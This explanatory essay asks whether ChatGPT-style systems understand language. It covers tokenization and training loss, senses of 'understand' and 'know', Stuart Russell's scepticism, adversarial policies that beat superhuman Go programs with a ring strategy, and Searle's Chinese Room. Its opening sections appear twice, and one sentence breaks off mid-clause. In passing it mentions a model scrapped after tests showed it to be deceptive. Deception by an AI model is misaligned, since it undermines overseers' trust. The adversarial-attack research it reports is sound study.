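# Do ChatGPT-style systems understand language, or only manipulate text?

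## How chatbots work, and what it means to understand or to know

ChatGPT and its competitors are computer programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Each is built on a language model, a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text and then usually trained further to act as an assistant. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have disagreed about whether these programs understand the words they produce. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in 2023 that they "probably don't know anything at all", while other researchers saw the first signs of general intelligence in them.

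*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) starts from Descartes, who could imagine a machine that imitates speech but not one that replies sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Language models now do roughly that, so the debate is now about what this ability shows. Much of this debate goes wrong early because people have different ideas of how the models work and use "understand" and "know" to mean several different things.

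### From text to prediction

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. The cuts need not respect meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers that acts as a position in a space of many dimensions. Training sets these positions, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up close together.

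So far "bat" has the same vector in a text about baseball as in a text about caves. A mechanism called attention separates them. At each layer of the network, attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, and the weights are larger for the tokens that matter more in that context. If "baseball" came earlier, the features of "bat" that have to do with animals may drop away. Many such operations run side by side, and some specialise, for instance in linking a verb to its subject. From the vectors that come out of the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

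P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The model computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The error, called the loss, is the average of −log P over all the tokens in that text, where P is the probability the model gave each token. Suppose the text "the cat" continues with "sat on the", and the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The values of −log P (with natural logarithms) are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If more training raises the probability of "sat" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54. A perfect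 predictor would score 0, and assigning equal probability to 100,000 tokens would score about 11.5.

Counting how often each phrase occurs cannot produce good predictions. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, calculates that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences, so almost none of them appear in any corpus. Older statistical models therefore looked back only about three words. A neural network instead learns a function that also gives probabilities for sequences absent from its training data. A large part of the dispute is over what that function must contain to work well.

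### The model and the system around it

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, often trillions of words. This yields a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, then on human judgements of which responses are better. Models that reason before answering are then also trained to produce a long run of intermediate tokens that works through the problem.

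How deep this second stage goes is disputed. Schüle thinks that it steers the output and leaves the model's representation of language much as it was, and points to early GPT models that showed similar abilities with meaning before anyone had aligned them. Millière and Buckner lean the other way. They describe a "redescription fallacy": the inference that, because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. One of their objections is that post-training optimises the model for other things. The other, which I think would hold even if Schüle were right,

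## How chatbots work, and what it means to understand or to know

ChatGPT and its competitors are computer programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Each is built on a language model, a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text and then usually trained further to act as an assistant. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have disagreed about whether such programs understand the words they produce. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in 2023 that they "probably don't know anything at all", while other researchers saw the first signs of general intelligence in them.

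*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) starts from Descartes, who could imagine a machine that imitates speech but not one that responds sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Language models now do roughly that, so the debate has moved to what that ability shows. Much of this debate goes wrong early because people picture the machinery differently and use "understand" and "know" to mean different things.

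### From text to prediction

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token a number. The cuts may not match the meaningful parts of a word. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers that acts as a position in a space of many dimensions. Training sets these positions, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up close together.

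So far "bat" has the same vector in a text about baseball as in a text about caves. A mechanism called attention separates them. At each layer of the network, attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, and the weights are larger for tokens that matter more in that context. If "baseball" came earlier, the features of "bat" that have to do with animals may drop away. Many such operations run side by side, and some specialise, for instance in linking a verb to its subject. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

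P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −log P over the tokens of the training text, where P is the probability the model gave each token. Suppose a model is given "the cat" and the text continues "sat on the". If the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, the values of −log P (using natural logarithms) are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If further training raises the probability of "sat" to 0.5, the loss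 falls to 0.54. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that gave 100,000 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 11.5.

Counting how often each phrase occurs is not enough to predict text well. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) calculates that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words, so nearly all of them appear in no corpus. Older statistical models got around this by using only about the last three words to predict the next. A neural network instead learns a function that also covers sequences absent from its training data. Much of the dispute is about what that function must contain to work well.

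### The model and the system around it

Developers call this first stage pretraining. It uses a corpus of text, often trillions of words, and produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may add more questions instead of answering, as if continuing a quiz. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of requests with good responses, and then on human judgements of which responses are better. They also train many models to solve problems, which teaches the models to produce a long run of intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the answer.

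Researchers disagree about how much this second stage changes a model. Schüle thinks that aligning a model with guidelines steers its output but leaves its representation of language much as it was, citing early GPT models that handled meaning about as well before alignment. Millière and Buckner give post-training more weight. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because a model learned by predicting tokens, that is all it does. They object that post-training optimises the model for other things, and that a learning objective doesn't completely describe the system it shaped. The second objection holds even if Schüle is right.

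Chatbot products in 2026 combine a language model with a program that lets it search the web, run code and keep notes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. If a user asks who won an election last week, the model alone can only decline or guess, because its weights were fixed when training ended, but the same model with a search tool can find the answer and report it. Whether the system then *knows* the result depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. Some philosophers hold that a notebook is part of a person's memory if the person consults it reliably, and van Duijn and colleagues apply the comparison to a harness with stored files. In practice, a test that shows ignorance in a model without a harness may reveal little about what the product can do, and the product may succeed at a task without relying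 much on what the model learned in training.

### Four senses of "understand"

In the least demanding sense, understanding a language means using it correctly. Researchers test this with sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet …", after which a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" even though the nearest noun is singular. Modern models pass such tests across a wide range of grammar. They also recognize many hints. For example, if someone's only praise for a colleague is that he is always on time, they can infer that the speaker thinks little of him. Little of the current debate is about this kind of understanding.

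Using language correctly doesn't settle whether a system understands it, though. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores all possible conversations and looks up each reply. It would converse flawlessly, but most people would deny that it understood a word. Real language models work differently, since they can memorise only so much and produce text found nowhere in their training data. But Block's example suggests a stronger sense of "understand", in which a system understands if it has inner representations of what the words are about, which his machine lacks. Given a list of chess moves, for example, such a system would internally track where the pieces stand and use that information to choose its next move. Whether a model has such representations is an empirical question, which researchers investigate using probes, simple classifiers that read information from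 a model's internal activity.

A third sense concerns reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. When a Parisian says "Paris", the word refers to the city. People who call a language model a stochastic parrot, meaning that it strings words together by probability without regard to meaning, deny that its words refer to anything. Representing a thing is different from referring to it. A model might contain a structure that matches the street plan of Paris, with nothing to tie it to Paris rather than to an exact copy of the city elsewhere. And a person who has only overheard the name of the mathematician Peano can refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him.

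The last question, separate from the other three, is whether a model consciously experiences meaning, as people do when they hear a sentence and grasp it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, treats this as its own topic and defines consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience. The evidence is different too. Van Duijn and colleagues find no agreed measure of consciousness in a model, and they count a model's own reports as weak evidence. That seems right, since a system trained on human writing would produce talk of feelings whether or not it had any. A model could use words correctly, represent their subject matter and refer to it without this settling whether it has experiences, and showing that it has none would not show that it lacks those other abilities. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists errors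 in both directions. People take fluent style as a sign of experience, or they take next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that a model has no access to meaning.

### Knowing a fact, and knowing how

Knowing that Vienna is the capital of Austria is different from knowing how to ride a bicycle. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is not just knowing facts about how to do it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, this has been the standard view since. A chatbot could have either kind of knowledge without the other. It might write correct German but misstate the grammar rule its sentences conform to, or recite the rules of chess and then make an illegal move.

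On the traditional account, knowledge of a fact is justified true belief, which means that the fact is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The third condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* also explains why few philosophers now think the three conditions are enough. In a case from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that water was there was true and they had a reason for it, but they didn't know it.

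On the main rival account, process reliabilism, whether a true belief is knowledge depends on whether the process behind it tends to produce many more true beliefs than false ones. The believer doesn't have to be able to give reasons. Good eyesight in daylight is a reliable process in this sense, unlike tossing a coin.

The two accounts call for different evidence about chatbots. If justification means having reasons, there must be grounds for the answer, such as a sound chain of steps or a source that states the fact. Judging reliability requires error rates, which depend on how the questions are grouped. The same model may be very dependable on capital cities and poor on obscure court cases. By the reliability account, it would then know many facts of the first kind and few of the second.

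Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, showed that whether a model knows something can depend on how knowledge is defined. They asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Under a strict definition, which requires a knower to also believe everything that follows from a fact and nothing that contradicts it, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. Under the justified-belief definition it did, because its step-by-step explanation was correct. The strict definition looks too strict for people as well, since nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, and many people who are sure that platypuses are mammals would still say that mammals don't lay eggs.

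Most tests of what models know define knowledge loosely. They give the model a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is …" and count a correct completion as knowledge. These tests are weak because a model may complete one wording with "Berlin" and another with "Hamburg". Other researchers avoid the word "knowledge" altogether, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the term "instrumental knowledge", coined to distinguish what AI systems can do from human states of mind.

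### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky and matters here because a test measures only performance.

A model can do well on a test without having the ability being tested. The questions, or near copies of them, may have been in its training data, or some superficial pattern may happen to go with the right answers. The usual sign is that its score collapses after a trivial change of wording. A model can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the experimenter's wording. Similarly, van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model that cannot reply in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.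 Comparisons with people are also often uneven, because the humans get practice trials and the model does not. So a single striking success or absurd mistake is weak evidence of whether a model has an ability, though arguments about chatbots often rely on such examples.

### What researchers think

Experts are divided. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) polled researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software, in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. It analysed the answers of 327 people who had recently published at the field's main conferences. Of these, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% when the statement allowed for training on images and other data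 too. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so people who disagreed may have had different senses of the word in mind. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed with the text-only statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily overrepresented, so the overall figure of 51% may slightly overstate agreement across the field.

A later poll offers only shaky evidence that researchers have warmed to the idea that these systems understand language. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a shift since 2022. But the 2022 statement was about what some model *could* do, and leaving a box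 unticked is not the same as saying that ChatGPT understands. For example, 47% left embodiment unticked, although ChatGPT has no body. When asked directly whether current systems are intelligent, only 29% said yes. Consciousness was marked as missing by 63%, so at least a quarter of the respondents listed consciousness as lacking but not understanding. They answered before models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and some may have changed their minds since.

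Philosophers are more likely than computer scientists to deny that language models know anything. Fierro and colleagues asked about a hundred people, mostly from these two fields, whether language models know anything now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could know things in principle, 55% of the computer scientists and 24% of the philosophers said yes. About half of the computer scientists also accepted that true belief is enough for knowledge, while about half of the philosophers rejected this.

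## Stuart Russell's view that chatbots probably know nothing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said that chatbots "probably don't know anything at all" in an undated interview for The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. The interviewer mentions an essay "published this week", evidently *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* by Marcus and Rempel Garner, who wrote that Microsoft had released its Bing chatbot "earlier this month", which was February 2023. So Russell was speaking at the end of February or the start of March, about three months after ChatGPT came out and shortly before GPT-4 did.

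### The argument from fluent English

When a person answers a question in clear, well-organised English, we usually assume that the answer is based on knowledge. Russell thinks people carry this assumption over to chatbots, where it may be false. He called the models behind them "probably very sophisticated parrots". Developers train these models on billions of words of text to predict the next word from the 3,000 or so before it. In his account, a model in effect draws on the most similar passages in that text, transforms them to fit and outputs the next word. It could do this without any idea that there is a world, that language is about it, that questions have true answers, or that facts must agree with one another.

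If a process without knowledge can produce good English, then a chatbot's fluency is weak evidence that it knows things, but it isn't evidence of ignorance. To conclude that chatbots "probably don't know anything", Russell also needs either a correct description of how they produce text or examples of answers that a system with knowledge would not give.

Russell's description of ChatGPT is the weaker support for his view. In his written evidence to the US Senate that July, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he called it "effectively a 3,000-gram language model". This likens ChatGPT to older statistical models, which looked back only about three words instead of 3,000. The comparison fits ChatGPT's input and output. But Schüle's calculation showed that counting phrases already fails at ten words, so the network must compute its predictions in some other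 way, and the dispute is over whether that way involves knowledge.

Russell allowed for this. He told The Innovator that he said "probably" because "we really have no idea how they work".

### The elephant and the cat

As evidence from actual answers, Russell cites an exchange with ChatGPT that a friend, Prasad Tadepalli, sent him on 6 December 2022, within a week of the program's release. When asked which is bigger, an elephant or a cat, ChatGPT replied that an elephant is. When asked which is *not* bigger than the other, it replied, "Neither an elephant nor a cat is bigger than the other."

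The right answer to the second question is the cat. Anyone who knows that an elephant is bigger than a cat can answer both questions from that one fact. ChatGPT's second reply implies that the two animals are the same size. A misreading of the oddly worded question might explain picking the wrong animal, but this reply is false about both. It also follows the question's wording closely, turning "not bigger than the other" into "neither … is bigger than the other", a stock phrase for things that are equal. One would expect this from a program that fits words to words. Russell told the Senate that ChatGPT made the two statements "consecutively". If that means in one conversation, the model computed the second answer from text that included the first.

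*Stuart Russell*, an undated set of UC Davis teaching slides on his work, lists the exchange with two similar failures. ChatGPT named 9,999,999,998 as the largest even number, although adding 2 gives a larger one. It also calculated that if someone starts with 20 euros and gives 10 to a friend, the two have 30 euros in total.

Such errors could mean that the model knew nothing or that its knowledge was patchy. Patchy knowledge fits the exchange at least as well, because the first elephant answer was correct. The contradiction is strong evidence that ChatGPT in 2022 did not answer every question about size from a single consistent record of how big things are. But it is compatible with the model having the information and some wordings of the question failing to bring it out.

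Russell's requirement that facts must agree resembles the strict definition of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues applied to a model's answers about platypuses, and people sometimes fail to meet it too. Many people who know the story of Noah will be misled and answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most would see the mistake at once if someone pointed it out, which is perhaps closer to what Russell means by knowing that facts must be consistent. But the exchange ends before anyone tells ChatGPT about the contradiction, so we can't see how it would have responded.

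The examples are also skewed by selection, because people share a chatbot's absurd answers and ignore the dull correct ones. The reliability account of knowledge requires an error rate, which one bad answer can't provide. Russell conceded much of this in his testimony, acknowledging that ChatGPT had answered a vast number of questions perfectly well and calling the evidence against it "anecdotal".

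Nobody seems to have published a test of the elephant question on current models. Current models very probably get it right, since a model that solves olympiad problems has to track much longer chains of comparisons. But a correct answer would be weak evidence of understanding, because the exchange has been on the web for years and may well be in the training data. A better test would use new pairs of things and ask about each pair in four ways: which is bigger, which is smaller, which is not bigger and which is not smaller. A program that picked at random would get all four right for one pair once in 16 attempts, and for five pairs about once in a million.

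### The Go programs that lost to an amateur

Russell's other argument is a comparison with the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging whether a group is alive (safe from capture) or dead. Programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017 and kept improving. By Russell's figures, the best program, KataGo, was rated around 5200 in early 2023, compared with 3800 for the best human.

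Two of his students, Michael Dennis and Adam Gleave, suspected that these programs would fail to understand some positions. They designed one by hand, and every program chose the wrong move, but the position was too contrived to arise in a real game. So the team automated the search for weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, describes this search.

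The team trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. Its network started with random weights and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When planning ahead, the adversary could run KataGo's network to predict the reply to each possible move, but it had no access to the network's weights. A beginner loses every game to KataGo, so the researchers started the adversary against older and weaker versions. Once it won often enough, they moved it on to stronger versions and let KataGo search further ahead.

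The first weakness the adversary found was close to a technicality. When KataGo played without search, the adversary could get it to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The adversary won 99.9% of these games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained the adversary again.

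This time the adversary learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo lets this happen and loses the whole ring. Russell describes the shape as "a sort of circular sandwich". Against the version with the passing rule, the adversary won all 1,048 games in which KataGo did not search, and 1,007 of 1,052 in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

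Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go, which is how the researchers could tell that they had found a weakness in KataGo rather than built a better player. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team whom Russell calls "a decent amateur", learned the strategy and used it to beat all the leading programs himself. Russell has sometimes slightly overstated the result. He said that the method beat KataGo "every time", and he told the Senate that an "average human player" could do it, whereas Wang and colleagues refer to human experts.

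Russell concluded that the Go programs had never learned what a group of stones is or how to tell whether it is alive. He thought they had learned, at most, many "fragmentary approximations" that cover the usual cases.

KataGo's weakness seems to go beyond one unfamiliar shape, because training on that shape did not cure it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The resulting versions held off the original adversary but lost to newly trained ones. One new adversary used a completely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

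For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design that language models use, but ring attacks beat that too. The table gives win rates for ring attacks from both papers. The first two rows show the 2022 program before any of these defences.

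| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

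The defences did some good, since adversaries won less often against trained versions that searched deeply. But the way they failed supports Russell's diagnosis. To a human player, the variants of the ring look much alike and are about equally easy to counter. A KataGo that had learned to counter one variant still lost to the next, as if it had learned the examples but not what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues write that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs "easily learn".

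### Does the lesson carry over to language?

Russell thinks the same thing is going on with language models, "except worse". Part of the lesson does seem to carry over. Nearly everyone, Russell included, had concluded from years of superhuman results that Go programs understood the game, but the programs had a gap that a novice could see. Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so similar gaps in other systems would not be surprising. The elephant error also took far less effort to find than the ring.

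The cause may be different, though. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this caused the trouble, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake. Language models learn from text by millions of people who make different mistakes and correct one another.

The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because nobody can train a program on huge numbers of games against a Go professional whose play never changes. If someone could, the program might find weaknesses that look just as silly by the standard of KataGo's play.

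The Go case supports a weaker conclusion than the one Russell drew about chatbots. A program with no grasp of which groups are alive could not beat professionals. "Fragmentary approximations" is a good description of what KataGo seems to have. The equivalent for a chatbot would be broad knowledge that is unreliable in unexpected places, which is much more than knowing nothing. In his Senate testimony, Russell made the more modest claim that apparently superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory", because the systems may fail in situations unlike their training data.

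### From parrots to "we don't know"

Within weeks of the interview, Russell was placing more emphasis on how little anyone understood about the models. In April 2023, D'Cruze, in *'We haven't the faintest idea'* (2023), quoted him on a chatbot's ability to write out a mathematical proof as a Shakespeare sonnet. Russell thought that probably nothing close to this was in the training data, and that nobody had any idea how the model did it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier account, in which a model finds similar passages and transforms them. To turn a proof into a sonnet, a model has to keep the steps in order while fitting them to a metre and a rhyme scheme. If it can do that by transforming passages, the result depends more on the transformations than on the passages, and the transformations may amount to some grasp of the proof. On American radio the same day, in Science Friday's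 *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), he said the models had "remarkable abilities" and called them black boxes.

By May he was openly agnostic. Referring to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a CNN interview, he said that a language model is "more than just a parrot", but also, "We don't know if they know things." He still mostly doubted that language models would lead to real intelligence, but he took seriously a report by Microsoft researchers who had spent weeks with GPT-4 and saw "sparks" of general intelligence in it. He now thought of language models as one piece of a jigsaw puzzle, though nobody was yet sure of the piece's shape.

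Russell held up a piece of paper to illustrate the uncertainty. A paragraph read from it may sound intelligent, but nobody thinks the paper itself is intelligent; it carries information from an intelligent person. He asked where language models lie between the paper and a human being. He said we don't know, and that they might be "just very clever pieces of paper".

Comparing a chatbot to a sheet of paper is useful because it separates the intelligence in a text from the intelligence of whatever produced the copy. But the words on paper stay the same whatever anyone asks, while a chatbot fits its replies to questions nobody has asked before. Russell granted in July that language models "clearly" do more than paper, but he thought an answer that looks original might still be a blend of existing answers from similar sources. He doubted people could judge this by reading the answers, because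 they can't switch off the impression that good prose makes on them.

Russell used chess to make his doubt more precise. A language model is trained on a great many recorded games, but by about move 18 a new game may differ from all of them, and the model may then produce a move that makes no sense. He suggested that the models may be "hallucinating all the time" and sound right only because most of their output happens to agree with the training data. On this view, a model has no internal representation of the board, and its play should get much worse once a game differs from all the recorded ones. Researchers have tested this prediction with several board games.

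Russell repeated this hedged doubt in his Senate testimony in July, saying that, as far as anyone knew, ChatGPT "may not be answering questions in the usual sense". He cited its invented facts and the elephant exchange as evidence that it was not consulting a coherent model of the world. He said that AI still needed breakthroughs, including a design that guarantees a consistent world model. Some of his other points are now out of date. He said that language models could not deliberate for long before answering, because each input passes through a fixed number of layers, and that they could not add long numbers correctly. Reasoning models now write out long workings before they answer, and the program around a model can do the addition by running code.

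### What Russell has said since 2025

Russell's more recent interviews are mostly about risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people in every respect. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argued that the risk of human extinction from present AI systems is at least 100,000 times higher than he would accept.

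Russell came closest to returning to this subject in a January interview with Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper. He said that large language models seem intelligent to many people but are running into limits. He considered reasoning models closer to AGI, though he thought reaching it would probably still require new ideas, and he said that some models now hallucinate less. He described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that search systematically through possible reasoning steps. On that description, a separate program would do part of the reasoning, but many reasoning models learn in training to produce the steps themselves. In February, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a podcast summary, he called the current approach to AI "fundamentally impoverished" and said that only scaling had hidden its limits.

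These are judgements about how far the technology can go. Someone could agree with all of them and still think a chatbot knows that elephants are bigger than cats.

In October 2026 Russell spoke to the technology news site The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI had scrapped a model that tests showed to be deceptive. "I think it's about time," he said. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports his view that perfect alignment with human goals is out of reach and his call for governments to certify models before release. It doesn't mention whether the models know or understand anything, so it gives no reason to think he has changed his mind on that since 2023.

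## The case that text alone cannot teach meaning

Russell's doubts are based largely on mistakes that language models make, and a better model might not make them. Other sceptics base their arguments on what language models are, or on what they learn from. The oldest of these arguments would apply even to a chatbot that never got anything wrong.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle discussed programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Anyone who understands the story knows that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. The Yale programs could also fill such gaps, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer running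 the right program literally understands.

Searle, a philosopher, imagines sitting in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and a rulebook in English tells him which characters to hand back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and he is handing back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument is roughly this:

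1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran that program would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

In 1990 Searle gave a more general version of the argument in *Scientific American*. He argued that programs manipulate symbols by their form (syntax), while thoughts are about things (semantics). Syntax is not enough for semantics, he said, so running a program is not enough for having a mind. Most of the dispute is about the claim that syntax is not enough, which the Chinese room is meant to make obvious.

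According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored characters, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", found a gap in this answer. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, even though they share a body. Searle thought this absurd, because the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese process in him only matches squiggles with squiggles. But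 the two sides disagree precisely about whether matching squiggles in a complicated enough way amounts to understanding.

McCarthy found a real gap in the argument, because the first premise fails if something other than the man understands. But the systems reply shows only that the system might understand. The only reason it gives to think the system does understand is its good answers, which Ned Block's machine would also give by looking up every reply.

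The room's scale is another weakness. A small language model with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person doing one a second would need about 500 years per token. It's hard to be confident about what such a process would or wouldn't understand by picturing a man with a rulebook. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light isn't electromagnetic waves, because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. Searle could reply that speed is irrelevant to understanding, but he would need an argument for that.

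The *robot reply* is closer to the question of learning from text. Its proponents grant that a program that only exchanges text doesn't understand, and propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle noted that this already gives up strong AI, since it adds a causal connection with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

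The first of these answers seems right, and it supports the view that text is not enough. The second again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing does. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected in 1989 that a camera turns light into signals by a physical process, not by symbol manipulation, so the man can't do that part of the robot's work by following rules.

Searle thought that machines can understand, because brains are machines that do. He thought an artificial machine would need "causal powers equal to those of the brain" to understand, though he didn't say what those powers are. He meant his argument to cover "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which includes a neural network running on ordinary chips. If the argument is sound, it applies to every chatbot, whatever its developers trained it on, so we can't use it to work out what is missing from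 text in particular.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would look up a character and find only more characters, and looking those up would lead only to others. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, thinks an adult might just about manage it by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world, as scholars have done to decipher ancient scripts. Someone learning a *first* language this way would have nothing to rely on.

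Harnad thinks a program that manipulates symbols by their shapes is in the second position. People can interpret its symbols, but that interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could mean something to the system itself.

Harnad's proposed solution is to connect some of the symbols to the senses. The system learns from sensory input which features identify horses and which identify stripes, and attaches a name to each category. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Only some words, perhaps quite few, need to be grounded directly in this way, because the rest can be grounded through definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated that about 1% of a dictionary's words are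 enough to define all the others.

A language model has much more information to learn from than a dictionary provides. It learns from how people use "horse" in millions of sentences, and its vectors, unlike the shapes of characters, reflect that use. But if it is trained only on text, everything it learns about horses still comes from other words.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation between forms and what people use them to communicate:

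M ⊆ E × I

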